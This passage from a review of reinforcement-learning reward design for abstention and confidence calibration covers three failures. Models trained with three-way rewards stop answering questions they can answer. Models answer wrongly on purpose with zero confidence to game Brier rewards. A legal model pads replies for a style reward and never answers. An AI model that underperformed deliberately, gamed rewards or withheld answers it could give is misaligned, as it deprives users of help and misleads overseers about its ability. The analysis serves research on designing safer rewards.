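The part in brackets, v − v₀, grows like the pull of a spring as the model moves away, but the factor in front shrinks much faster. For a model that started at v₀ = 2, the anchor's pull is about 60 times weaker at v = −7 than at v = 0. So if v falls far enough, the model stops learning anything about answering from the reward, and the anchor stops pulling it back.

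The anchor's penalty for silence is also small, even at its maximum. For a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, complete silence has a KL penalty of about 2.1β, or 0.02 points per question at β = 0.01. Che and colleagues estimate that β would have to exceed 0.116 before complete silence scored worse than such a starting model. Developers typically use values between 0.001 and 0.05.

This weakness comes from the direction in which developers usually measure KL divergence. They average over what the trained model now produces, so answers it no longer gives hardly count. The opposite version averages over what the starting model would have produced, and it grows without limit as those answers disappear. According to Che and colleagues, this version would keep the model answering at a low rate, roughly in proportion to β. An entropy bonus, another common addition that rewards varied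 outputs, wouldn't help because its slope fades in the same way.

### A reward curve that looks like progress

Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, with a 25% chance of success, and 20% are easy, with a 95% chance. This is close to the mixture Che and colleagues used. With a penalty of 4.5, answering earns an average of −3.125 on a hard question and 0.725 on an easy one.

| Policy | Average reward per question |
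|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.355 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.145 |

Going silent therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement in reward. The loss on the easy questions averages only 0.145 points per question, and the gain on the hard questions hides it.

Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the average reward rises towards zero from below, and the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. The reward curve therefore climbs steeply and levels off just below zero, as it might in a successful run. A developer who also plots coverage will notice the problem immediately. A reward that stays at zero is also a warning sign, because a model that answered the right questions would earn more than zero. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a study of models trained to judge whether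 evidence is sufficient, cites this result as the reason for its pre-registered check on false positives.

### How GRPO rewrites the penalty

None of this depends on GRPO, but the standard version of GRPO adds another problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, this is fairly harmless. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, in large groups, the division gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest questions, but a higher success rate still always counts as better. With a three-way reward, the division can change which behavior training favors.

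When a model has almost stopped answering, a group of eight replies might contain seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The rewards are then seven zeros and −4.5, with an average of −0.5625 and a standard deviation of 1.49, so the wrong answer's score is (−4.5 + 0.5625)/1.49, or −2.65. If the single answer is right instead, its reward is 1, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, which gives a score of the same size, +2.65. Raising the penalty to 100 would leave the wrong answer's score at −2.65, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the penalty.

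When answers are this rare, the designer's penalty therefore has no effect, and every penalty acts like a penalty of 1. For groups of G replies and a model that answers with probability p, the average push toward answering is approximately

p × (2q − 1) × √(G − 1).

This is positive whenever q is above 0.5. With a designed penalty of 4.5, answering should score better than abstaining only when q is above 0.82, so a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.65 points on average by answering. GRPO still trains it to answer more.

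When answers are common, the division changes the size of the push but not its direction, so training makes the model less likely to answer that same question. The opposing pushes balance at an answer rate on the order of 1/G, where G is the number of replies the developer samples per question. How often the model answers questions with success rates between 0.5 and 0.82 therefore depends mainly on G, which is unrelated to the harm of a mistake.

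Some developers discard groups in which every reply earns the same reward and sample new ones. Che and colleagues show that this doesn't help. A model that answers 0.1% of the time will abstain in all eight replies of a group 99.2% of the time. Discarding those groups strengthens each training step, but each step takes proportionally more samples, so the average push from the reward per sampled reply stays the same.

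The size of the reward for abstaining can also stop mattering, because a lone abstention among wrong answers gets the same score however slightly its reward exceeds theirs. This happened with the search agents that earned 0.05 for refusing. The same effect probably explains a result in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TruthRL and varied the reward for abstaining. When abstaining earned −1, the same as a mistake, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the share of questions it answered dropped abruptly, even though a model should still answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right.

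Raising the reward further made little difference on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. Coverage was 52%, 51% and 47% with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The same change had a larger effect in the TruthRL experiments on CRAG, where it raised abstention by 18 percentage points.

### Testing what the silent models could do

A model may stop answering because it has become worse at the task, in which case its silence is reasonable. Che and colleagues designed their main experiment to rule this out. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions, 80% of them hard for the model (a 15–35% success rate) and 20% easy (at least 90%). Each reply had to start with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, and a refusal ended the reply. This let them read the exact probability of answering from the model's output instead of estimating it from samples.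 They also used a training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the distortion this division causes in GRPO couldn't be the cause.

They tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000.

For the forced-answer test, they set the first token to the answering symbol and sampled 256 answers to each question. On average, 94–97% of the answers were correct throughout training. They also checked each question separately. A question passed if they could be 95% confident that the model's success rate on it was above 0.82, which requires about 86% of the 256 answers to be correct. Between 432 and 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the run, passed at every checkpoint, so the models had stopped answering questions they could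 still answer.

To find the cause, Che and colleagues repeated each run without the reward signal from the hard questions, keeping everything else the same, including the anchor and the random numbers. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 at every measurement. The silence on easy questions therefore came from the penalties on hard ones, as the theory predicts for a shared readout.

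At the end of training, the reward's gradient for the silent models on a fixed batch of questions was exactly 0, and the anchor's gradient was below 0.000000001. In the control run, the reward's gradient at the same step was 108.

The training curves were misleading, as the theory suggests they would be. Average reward rose over the first measurement window in two of the three runs, and the third run collapsed before the window ended.

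A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, was more cautious before training, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to abstain. During training, its median probability of answering the easy questions fell to near 0.0001 and stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps. In the corresponding control run, which started from the same point, that probability reached 0.93 within ten steps.

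The 7B model then recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. In the theory, it recovers because the readout keeps getting sharper, very slowly, while the model is almost silent. The few answers it still gives are increasingly to easy questions, until answering gains more reward than it loses on average and training starts to favor answering. The recovery time is extremely sensitive to the details of the run, and the 1.5B models did not recover within 8,000 steps.

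The recovery was also incomplete. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still silent on many of the easy questions. This single run shows that recovery is possible, but not how often it happens. A developer who stopped training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps would not see the recovery.

### Where three-way rewards have worked

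TruthRL (Wei and colleagues) and TIAR (Pan and colleagues) both reduced wrong answers without a collapse. Che and colleagues see no contradiction. The distortion in GRPO turns other penalties into a penalty of 1, which both methods already use, so it doesn't affect them. Their training questions may also have been easy enough, or come with enough supporting documents, that answering every question didn't lose reward on average.

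The published figures fit this explanation. Before TruthRL training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was slightly above break-even on the CRAG questions. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same model and three-way reward on Natural Questions, where the model started with 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong. Its answers therefore lost more reward than they earned, and it fell into what *KARL* calls an "abstention trap". With 64 questions per training batch, it soon abstained on everything and stopped learning.

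With larger batches, accuracy still dropped early in training, but the collapse was less severe. The fully trained model abstained on 54% of questions and got 35% right. A penalty of 1 is therefore not safe by itself. Batch size also mattered, and the theory doesn't account for it because it describes average behavior.

Gao and colleagues trace the trap to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training. In such a group, abstaining always scores best, and no right answer pushes the other way. Their remedy works in two stages:

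1. On half of the questions, the model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so these groups have no effect. On the other half, abstaining earns 1 if none of the sampled answers is right and −1 if any of them is.
2. The rule from the second half then applies to every question.

The model trained this way got 43% right, 17% wrong and abstained on 41%, compared with 35%, 12% and 54% under the three-way reward. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, so which model is better depends on how harmful a mistake is. Using right-or-wrong rewards on all the questions in the first stage made the model stop abstaining completely, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

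These results also cover some cases that Che and colleagues did not test, since their experiments used only Qwen2.5 models and a designated first token for refusing. Gao and colleagues found the collapse in a Llama model that wrote its refusals as ordinary text. Bottman and Oblomkov's maths model abstained on the final line of its reply, and its answers disappeared between steps 40 and 80, which is slower than ten steps but still early in training.

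The evidence is also limited to models with at most 8 billion parameters, giving short answers that a program or another model could easily mark. Che and colleagues chose their mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose reward, so their experiments show what happens in that case but not how often developers create it. Their proof also doesn't fully cover an ordinary language model, in which the same parameters determine both whether it answers and what it says.

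A model can also avoid collapse by becoming more accurate during training, as seems to have happened in Bottman and Oblomkov's run at 1.25 times the break-even penalty. Che and colleagues' theory allows for this, but they expect collapse in most cases, because a model that has nearly stopped answering gets very little feedback to learn from. At four times the break-even penalty, the maths model's accuracy on the problems it still answered rose to 77–80%, but it needed 90% to break even.

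### Deciding at deployment instead

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove the option to abstain from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The term αY rewards accuracy. The rest is based on the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the reported confidence and the outcome, so a lower Brier score is better. This makes it a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a model earns the most on average by reporting its true chance of being right.

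If the model has a chance q of being right and reports a confidence of c, the reward pushes the report with a force of 2(q − c), which has no σ′ in it. A model that reports 0 on a question it gets right 95% of the time is pushed strongly upward, whereas a model that has stopped answering gets almost no push. The weight α must be above 1, because with a lower weight a model can gain by getting hard questions wrong on purpose (see the next section). Che and colleagues used α = 2.

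Whoever deploys the model adds abstention only after training. They decide how bad a mistake would be, calculate Chow's threshold and withhold every answer whose reported confidence is below it. The same model can then serve a trivia app with a threshold of 0.5 and a medical service with a threshold of 0.99, without retraining.

Che and colleagues first compared the designs in simulations with a penalty of 4.5. Half of the simulated questions had a 90% success rate and half had 20%. The strength of the model's internal signal, meaning how well it separated the two kinds of question, varied between runs. The table gives coverage after training, including for a version of the abstain action whose anchor penalizes changes in the model's parameters instead of its outputs.

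| Internal signal | Best possible | Abstain action, KL anchor | Abstain action, parameter anchor | Confidence report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 23.4% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 46.8% | 44.2% |

The anchor clearly matters, because replacing it made the abstain action work when the signal was medium or strong. However, developers don't normally use the kind of anchor that replaced it. The confidence report came close to the best possible coverage at every signal strength.

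On real models, the repair also raised coverage. The 1.5B model was confident enough to answer 47% of its easy questions at the start and 78–81% after training. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run, the 7B model finished with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

These figures are less impressive as evidence of good calibration. If a model is right 69% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.69 on every question, its Brier score is 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.21. At 94% accuracy, the same approach would score about 0.06. Both trained models scored close to these values, so most of the improvement came from higher accuracy, not from confidence that better separated right answers from wrong ones, if the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same questions. The models also initially got most of the training questions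 wrong, so they probably learned many of the answers during training. That is still an advantage over the silent models, which had almost no chance to learn anything.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues provide a better test of whether the decision to abstain should be made outside the model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions with a reward for accuracy only. They then fitted a probe to estimate how likely each answer was to be right, and withheld the answers with the lowest estimates. To make the comparison fair, they set the cutoff so that each model answered exactly as many questions as a model trained to abstain.

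At equal coverage, the new method gave a share of wrong answers 1.5 percentage points lower on average than TruthRL, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. It beat two other ways of training abstention, R-Tuning and UCPO, by 8.1 and 9.4 points. The advantage over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where the gap was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on average. Training a model to abstain can therefore work about as well as using a cutoff, but the training fixes the coverage in advance.

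Zhang, Wang and colleagues also examined what TruthRL had taught the models by comparing them with the untrained starting models plus a cutoff based on *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when it answers the same question several times. The starting models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which the TruthRL models abstained, and 84.6% of those on which the cutoff triggered abstention. TruthRL was no better than the cutoff at choosing when to abstain, and its advantage came from giving better answers.

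A cutoff works only as well as the confidence estimate it relies on. Che and colleagues used a probe to read confidence from the model's internal state. They didn't test confidence that the model states in words, which they note may track its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often made the Llama model's own confidence signals less informative. A probe refitted after training remained much more informative, but fitting one requires access to the model's activations and a set of marked answers.

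Dividing by the standard deviation also causes problems here. Che and colleagues recommend dropping the division when training confidence reports, because it makes the scoring rule slightly improper. *AlphaBet* (2026) supports this with an experiment that trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events under two proper scoring rules. With the division, the forecasts became too extreme and scored worse under both rules, though the model picked the right outcome about as often as without it. Bereket and Leskovec had already derived a bias of this kind in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025).

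Developers may also be able to keep abstention in training and still adjust it later. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), Arora and colleagues train a model that takes a setting c as part of its input. A higher c makes the model more likely to use a safe fallback such as abstaining. Raising c from 0, which corresponds to ordinary training, cut a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, from about 79% to 9%. Its success rate fell by about 3 percentage points, so nearly all of the avoided errors became abstentions. By contrast, they found that a model can stop abstaining altogether when the fallback's reward follows the model's success rate during training.

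## Models that answer wrongly on purpose to earn confidence rewards

Rewarding a model for accurate confidence removes the reward for abstaining, but it can encourage the model to answer wrongly on purpose, because a model that is certain to fail can predict its result perfectly. For example, it can write "I don't know" where the grader counts that as an error, report a confidence of 0 and receive the full confidence reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

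### Why a certain error earns a perfect score

Without its accuracy term, the reward that Che and colleagues proposed is just the Brier reward, 1 − (Y − c)², with Y for the outcome and c for the reported confidence. If the model's chance of being right is q, the squared gap averages

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (c − q)² is the penalty for misreporting confidence. It is zero when the model reports c = q, which is why the rule is proper. The term q(1 − q) is the penalty for uncertainty. The model can't reduce it by changing c, but it can by changing q, because the term is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model that doesn't know the right answer can therefore still eliminate this penalty by deliberately giving an answer it is sure is wrong.

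An honest model with a 30% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 1 − 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.79. If it deliberately gives an answer that is certainly wrong and reports a confidence of 0, it gets 1.00. Even with a 90% chance of being right, a model that answers honestly has an expected reward of only 0.91.

Small drops in accuracy don't always lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose. The uncertainty penalty peaks at q = 0.5, so a model that is right 90% of the time loses reward if it becomes slightly less accurate. But replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 skips the accuracies in between and scores higher than the average honest attempt, so reinforcement training can strengthen that behavior if the model ever produces it.

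### What a correctness bonus changes

The accuracy term αY counters this by adding a bonus for a right answer. An honest model then expects

1 + (α − 1)q + q²,

while a model that is certainly wrong and reports 0 still gets 1.00.

| Chance of being right | No bonus | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.96 |
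| 90% | 0.91 | 1.36 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

Honest effort earns a higher expected reward than answering wrongly on purpose whenever q is above 1 − α. A bonus of 0.5 therefore removes the incentive to answer wrongly on questions the model gets right more than half the time, but not on harder ones. Che and colleagues prove in their Proposition 9 that when α is above 1, greater accuracy increases the expected reward at every level, because the slope of the expected reward with respect to q, α − 1 + 2c, is always positive.

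At exactly α = 1, a higher chance of success still raises the expected reward, but very little on the hardest questions. Going from 0 to 5% adds only 0.0025, compared with 0.0525 at α = 2.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses a bonus of α = 1 for right answers and proves that honest best effort earns the most. It also proves that a large enough bonus works with any proper scoring rule whose penalties are bounded. The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, has unbounded penalties. It gives ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence, so a right answer loses 4.6 points at 1% confidence and 6.9 at 0.1%. Whatever the bonus, a model earns more by failing deliberately on questions that are hard enough. With a bonus of 1, those are questions where its chance of being right is below about 65%.

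### Perfect calibration with no right answers

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They took a version that answered 63% of the questions correctly and trained it further with the Brier score as the only reward. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to 0%, but its Brier score and *expected calibration error* (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, across groups of answers with similar confidence) were both 0.00, which is perfect.

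Adding the correctness bonus prevented this. The table compares ordinary right-or-wrong training with training on the combined reward (RLCR). The last column shows averages over six other datasets the models had not trained on.

| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
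| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Accuracy was about one percentage point lower. On maths problems the gap was smaller (72.7% against 72.9%), and calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. But an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and a deployment threshold that relies on the model's reported confidence would often be wrong.

Damani and colleagues also tried using the Brier reward on its own while preventing it from changing the answers, by applying the training updates only to the part of the reply that discusses and states confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error was fairly low at 0.08. But the *AUROC*, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, was only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A deployment threshold based on these confidence reports could therefore do little to separate right answers from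 wrong ones. The combined reward reached an AUROC of 0.69.

The model learned even less about confidence when it was rewarded for saying "I don't know". With half a point for abstaining, its accuracy was 62.1%, but its calibration error was 0.31 when the researchers told it not to abstain and asked for its confidence. Such a reward only teaches a model whether its confidence is above or below one cutoff.

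Some wrong answers look deliberate but are not reward hacking. One model was shown worked examples of uncertainty analysis and then trained on maths with the combined reward. It scored only 44% on other subjects. It often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put a seemingly random number in the answer field. Its reward never favoured errors, though, and all its training problems had numerical answers. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to put arbitrary numbers in the answer field raised accuracy to 50%.

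### When only the hard questions suffer

With the logarithmic score, Damani and colleagues saw hacking in a toy task but no sign of it on HotpotQA. In the toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed an invalid answer, −1, with a confidence of 0. Under the logarithmic score with a bonus of 1, the model chose −1 almost every time. Under the Brier version, it kept predicting and got 34% right. On HotpotQA, the model still got 59.5% right under the logarithmic score.

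Those test questions came with all the evidence needed to answer them, so a model that failed on purpose only when evidence was missing could have escaped notice. In July 2026, Tan and colleagues looked for this selective failure. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of maths problems (BigMath and DeepMath-103K), HotpotQA, and a version of HotpotQA in which they removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for each question. They ran smaller checks on Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B.

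The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, averaged with equal weight on each difficulty level in a dataset. Setting α = 0.5 halves the correctness bonus relative to the Brier penalty.

| Reward | Failing on purpose pays below | BigMath | HotpotQA | DeepMath | HotpotQA, evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | never | 68% | 66% | 45% | 42% |
| Brier alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
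| Brier, α = 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 65% | 0% | 29% |
| Logarithmic, bonus of 1 | 65% | 64% | 65% | 0% | 9% |
| Brier, α = 1 | never | 67% | 65% | 43% | 42% |

Tan and colleagues leave open when hacking occurs in practice, but it may depend on the model's average accuracy under ordinary training. In their results, accuracy fell sharply only where that average was below the break-even chance. This resembles the accuracy condition for abstention collapse. The pattern comes from eight runs of one small model, so it needs testing elsewhere.

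In the dataset with missing evidence, the model lost a larger share of its correct answers on the harder questions. At α = 0.5, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% when all the evidence was present, from 43% to 23% when one paragraph was missing, and from 21% to 10% when both were. The last drop was only 11 points, but that was more than half of the model's correct answers on those questions. By the end of training, the replies included "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

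Selective hacking is harder to catch than a total collapse because overall accuracy can rise if the model improves on easy questions while it stops trying on hard ones. Comparing its accuracy at each difficulty level with that of a model trained only for correctness would reveal the problem.

### Conditions for a safe reward

To rule the exploit out in advance, Tan and colleagues describe a confidence reward by two functions: f(c), the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c), the reward for a wrong one. They call the pair *strictly non-hackable* if it meets three conditions:

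- f rises and g falls as confidence rises.
- Reporting the true chance of being right is the only report that earns the most.
- An honest model's expected reward rises with its chance of being right.

A *weakly non-hackable* reward allows ties. Right-or-wrong grading is an example, since it never rewards an error but gives an answer the same reward whatever confidence the model states.

For a proper rule, the slope of the honest model's expected reward is f(c) − g(c), and this gap never decreases as c rises. The third condition therefore holds if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is almost zero. With the Brier score and a bonus, the gap there is α − 1, which agrees with the result of Che and colleagues. With the logarithmic score, it is minus infinity.

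A designer can still use the logarithmic score by limiting how low the stated confidence can go. Tan and colleagues set the minimum confidence at 1/202 and cut the weight of the logarithmic term to about 0.19, so that a right answer earns more reward than a wrong one across the whole allowed range. Accuracy then matched that of ordinary training on all four datasets, and abstention stayed low.

Safe rewards can also come from the three-way reward. Suppose a model states a confidence of c and then enters many quizzes, each with a different Chow's threshold t. It answers in every quiz where t is below c, earning 1 if right and losing t/(1 − t) if wrong, and abstains in the rest for 0. Adding up the results over all thresholds gives

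f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c).

Tan and colleagues call this the Brier-log hybrid. Giving more weight to quizzes with low thresholds produces the Brier reward with α = 1. In both cases the model reports only one number, and the formula calculates what abstaining at each threshold would have earned.

The choice between safe rewards depends on whether overconfidence or underconfidence does more harm. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, reporting either 50% or 90% instead of 70% lowers its expected Brier reward by 0.04. Under the hybrid, reporting 50% lowers the expected reward by about 0.05 and reporting 90% lowers it by about 0.13, so the hybrid suits cases where overconfidence is dangerous. In the experiments, rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily generally produced less of it. Ordinary right-or-wrong training produced the most overconfidence, while models trained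 with either the Brier reward or the hybrid were well calibrated on BigMath.

The hybrid also lowered accuracy the most. On DeepMath it averaged 28%, compared with 43% for the Brier reward and 45% for ordinary training. A strictly non-hackable reward creates no incentive to fail on purpose, but it doesn't guarantee that training will go well. On this evidence, the Brier reward with a bonus of at least 1 is the better default.

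Some designers will want a model to withhold very uncertain answers, and Tan and colleagues describe doing this by subtracting f(p) and g(p) from a safe reward, where p is the chosen cutoff. This guarantees that greater accuracy earns more reward above p, but not that an honest attempt earns more than a deliberate error. With the Brier reward and p = 0.25, for example, a model with a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.0225 for an honest attempt and 0.0625 for an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0. The honest attempt earns more only when the chance of being right is above 50%, twice the intended cutoff.

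### What a stated confidence measures

All of these rewards assume that a model can learn to report its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what reported confidence tracks in eight existing models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told what would follow. It was then shown its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

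Stated confidence predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16. In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the probability the model had assigned to its chosen option identified right answers better than stated confidence did (AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68). It was not consistently better at predicting the later choice.

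If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some cutoff, its confidence will predict abstention better than it predicts a noisy outcome, and this alone could explain the gap. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model abstained, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit that is separate from the evidence for the answer.

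Activations inside Gemma 4 31B supported the same conclusion. A simple classifier using activations from just after the model answered, before it saw the question about abstaining, could predict whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. The best classifier for whether the answer was correct reached about 0.66.

A threshold on stated confidence may therefore partly reproduce the model's own inclination to abstain, including any excess caution. Training on outcomes should help, and the combined reward did raise AUROC for correctness on HotpotQA from 0.50 to 0.69. But Damani and colleagues didn't measure whether the model's readiness to commit had less influence on its stated confidence after training. Option probabilities aren't a general substitute for stated confidence, because in reasoning models they did worse in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran suggests training the internal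 state that produces both the stated confidence and the decision to abstain. The probe that Che and colleagues used is a step in that direction, since it is trained on whether the answers were right.

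## A legal model that stopped answering and chat models that over-refuse

A reward can favor replies that don't answer the question even when nobody sets a value for "I don't know" or for stated confidence. This happens when the scorer measures something, such as length or caution, that a non-answer can provide as well as an answer can.

### Rewarding a model for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. They chose a bad reward on purpose. It counted citations, legal terms and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. To put the three counts on one scale, they subtracted the starting model's average from each, divided by its standard deviation and capped the result at 3 in either direction. The reward was then

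1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length.

The questions came from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, and covered subjects such as hearsay, contract clauses and judicial ethics. Sahoo and Shenk prompted the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". They trained it on 476 questions with GRPO and tested it on 320 others, 20 from each task.

| | Before training | After training |
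|---|---|---|
| Replies that contained an answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Accuracy fell on every task, to zero on nine of them. Overall accuracy is the share of replies with an answer times the accuracy of those answers, which gives 0.900 × 0.556 = 0.500 before training and 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072 after. If the accuracy of the answers had stayed at 0.556, overall accuracy would have fallen further, to 0.061, so the missing answers account for the entire fall.

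One test question was about a contract clause that covers what happens if part of the agreement is unlawful. The original model correctly replied "Answer: Yes". The trained model wrote 203 words about the clause without answering the question.

These results give no good evidence that the model's legal reasoning improved or worsened. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.6% to 65.7% after training, but the second figure rests on only 35 answers and has a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 79%. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 54% to 20%, but the trained model gave only five answers there, one of them right. The mix of questions had also changed, since 24 of the 35 answers came from just three tasks. Based on its accuracy on each task, the original model would have got 20 or 21 right on a similar set of 35, compared with the trained model's 23.

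The lost answers weren't worth much. The original model got 160 questions right and 128 wrong, while the trained model got 23 right and 12 wrong. If a wrong answer loses more than about 1.2 times the credit a right answer earns, the trained model scores higher, and bad legal advice can easily do that much harm. Still, a short "I don't know" would have served users better than 193 words of legal prose that never reach a conclusion.

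### Was stalling the best response?

Sahoo and Shenk call this the "Saul Goodman effect", after the television lawyer, and prove that never answering is optimal under such a reward. They assume that a reply can have the same length, citations and legal terms whether or not it contains an answer. Leaving out the answer then doesn't lower the reward, so a policy that never answers earns at least as much as any policy with the same surface features. It earns more than a policy that sometimes replies with only "Answer: Yes", because that reply is short and has no citations.

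Under the same assumption, however, a long essay gets the same reward whether or not it ends with "Answer: Yes", so never answering is only one of many optimal policies. The reward discourages short replies but does not depend on whether the model commits to an answer, so something else must have made the model stop answering.

The model probably stopped answering because of a limit on reply length. Replies could have at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, which don't fit into 256 tokens. The average reply grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to 250 over the second half of training, and ended at exactly 256. The prompt asked for the answer last, so a reply that hit the limit ended before the answer. The reward also gave the model almost no incentive to omit the answer, because the words "Answer: Yes" count toward length like any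 others.

Sahoo and Shenk accept that this cutoff may explain part or all of the fall, though they had called the collapse strategic in an earlier abstract on the conference website. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would help settle the question, but they leave that to future work. Another option is a forced-answer test, which adds "Answer:" to each unfinished reply to see what the model writes next. In either case the model was reward hacking, since it got more reward for less useful replies. But a model that runs out of space hasn't really abstained, so this may not be a case of gamed abstention.

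The simplest fixes are to ask the model for its answer first and to stop rewarding extra length well before a response reaches the limit. Sahoo and Shenk also suggest a penalty of at least 0.5 for replies without an answer, though this would also penalize an honest "I don't know". They did not test any of these changes.

Their other proposal is to add a three-way correctness reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −1 for a wrong one. A bare "Answer: Yes" earns about −1.1 from the style reward, and replies late in training averaged about 1.0, so they calculate that the correctness reward needs a weight above 2. That is enough if the answer is certain to be right. But a model that is right 55.6% of the time gains an average of only 0.556 − 0.444, or about 0.11, times the weight by answering, so the weight would have to be about 19 for short answers to compete.

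### Three measures for catching it

Sahoo and Shenk propose three diagnostics for this kind of failure:

- The **Confidence Theater Score** runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of citations, legal terms and words in a reply.
- The **Citation Plausibility Rate** is the share of a reply's citations that have a believable form, averaged over replies. A full citation needs a known series of law reports and a plausible volume, page and year. A bare case name passes if each party's name has at least three letters. A reply without citations counts as 0.
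- The **Regret Gap** is the increase in the proxy reward minus α times the increase in the true reward, where α is a constant fitted on the first tenth of training. It grows when the proxy rises and correctness doesn't keep up.

The first one failed outright because it depends almost entirely on length, which the model learned to increase. It therefore rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and stayed near its maximum for both good and bad replies.

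The citation check was too lenient. In the replies to the smaller test set, all 12 case names passed, including a "Boxx v. Long" that appeared five times. The average rate was only 0.107 because most replies cited nothing the program could recognize. In the earlier abstract, Sahoo and Shenk stated that 89.3% of the citations were implausible, apparently by subtracting this average from 1. In the full paper, they warn against treating the low average as a rate of invented citations. One suspicious name, "Shoe v. Washington", is probably the real case *International Shoe v. Washington*, shortened by the program that extracted it. Telling real citations from invented ones requires searching a case database.

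The Regret Gap ended at about 1.1, which correctly indicates a problem. But fitting α requires the proxy and the true reward to move together early in training, and accuracy on the smaller test set fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, within the first tenth of the run. By then the model's KL divergence from its starting point was only 0.007, so the KL anchor barely restrained it. The most useful warning sign was the share of replies with an answer, which fell from 90% to 11%. This measure is much simpler than any of the three, and a developer can calculate it without knowing the right answers.

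### Raters who preferred evasive replies

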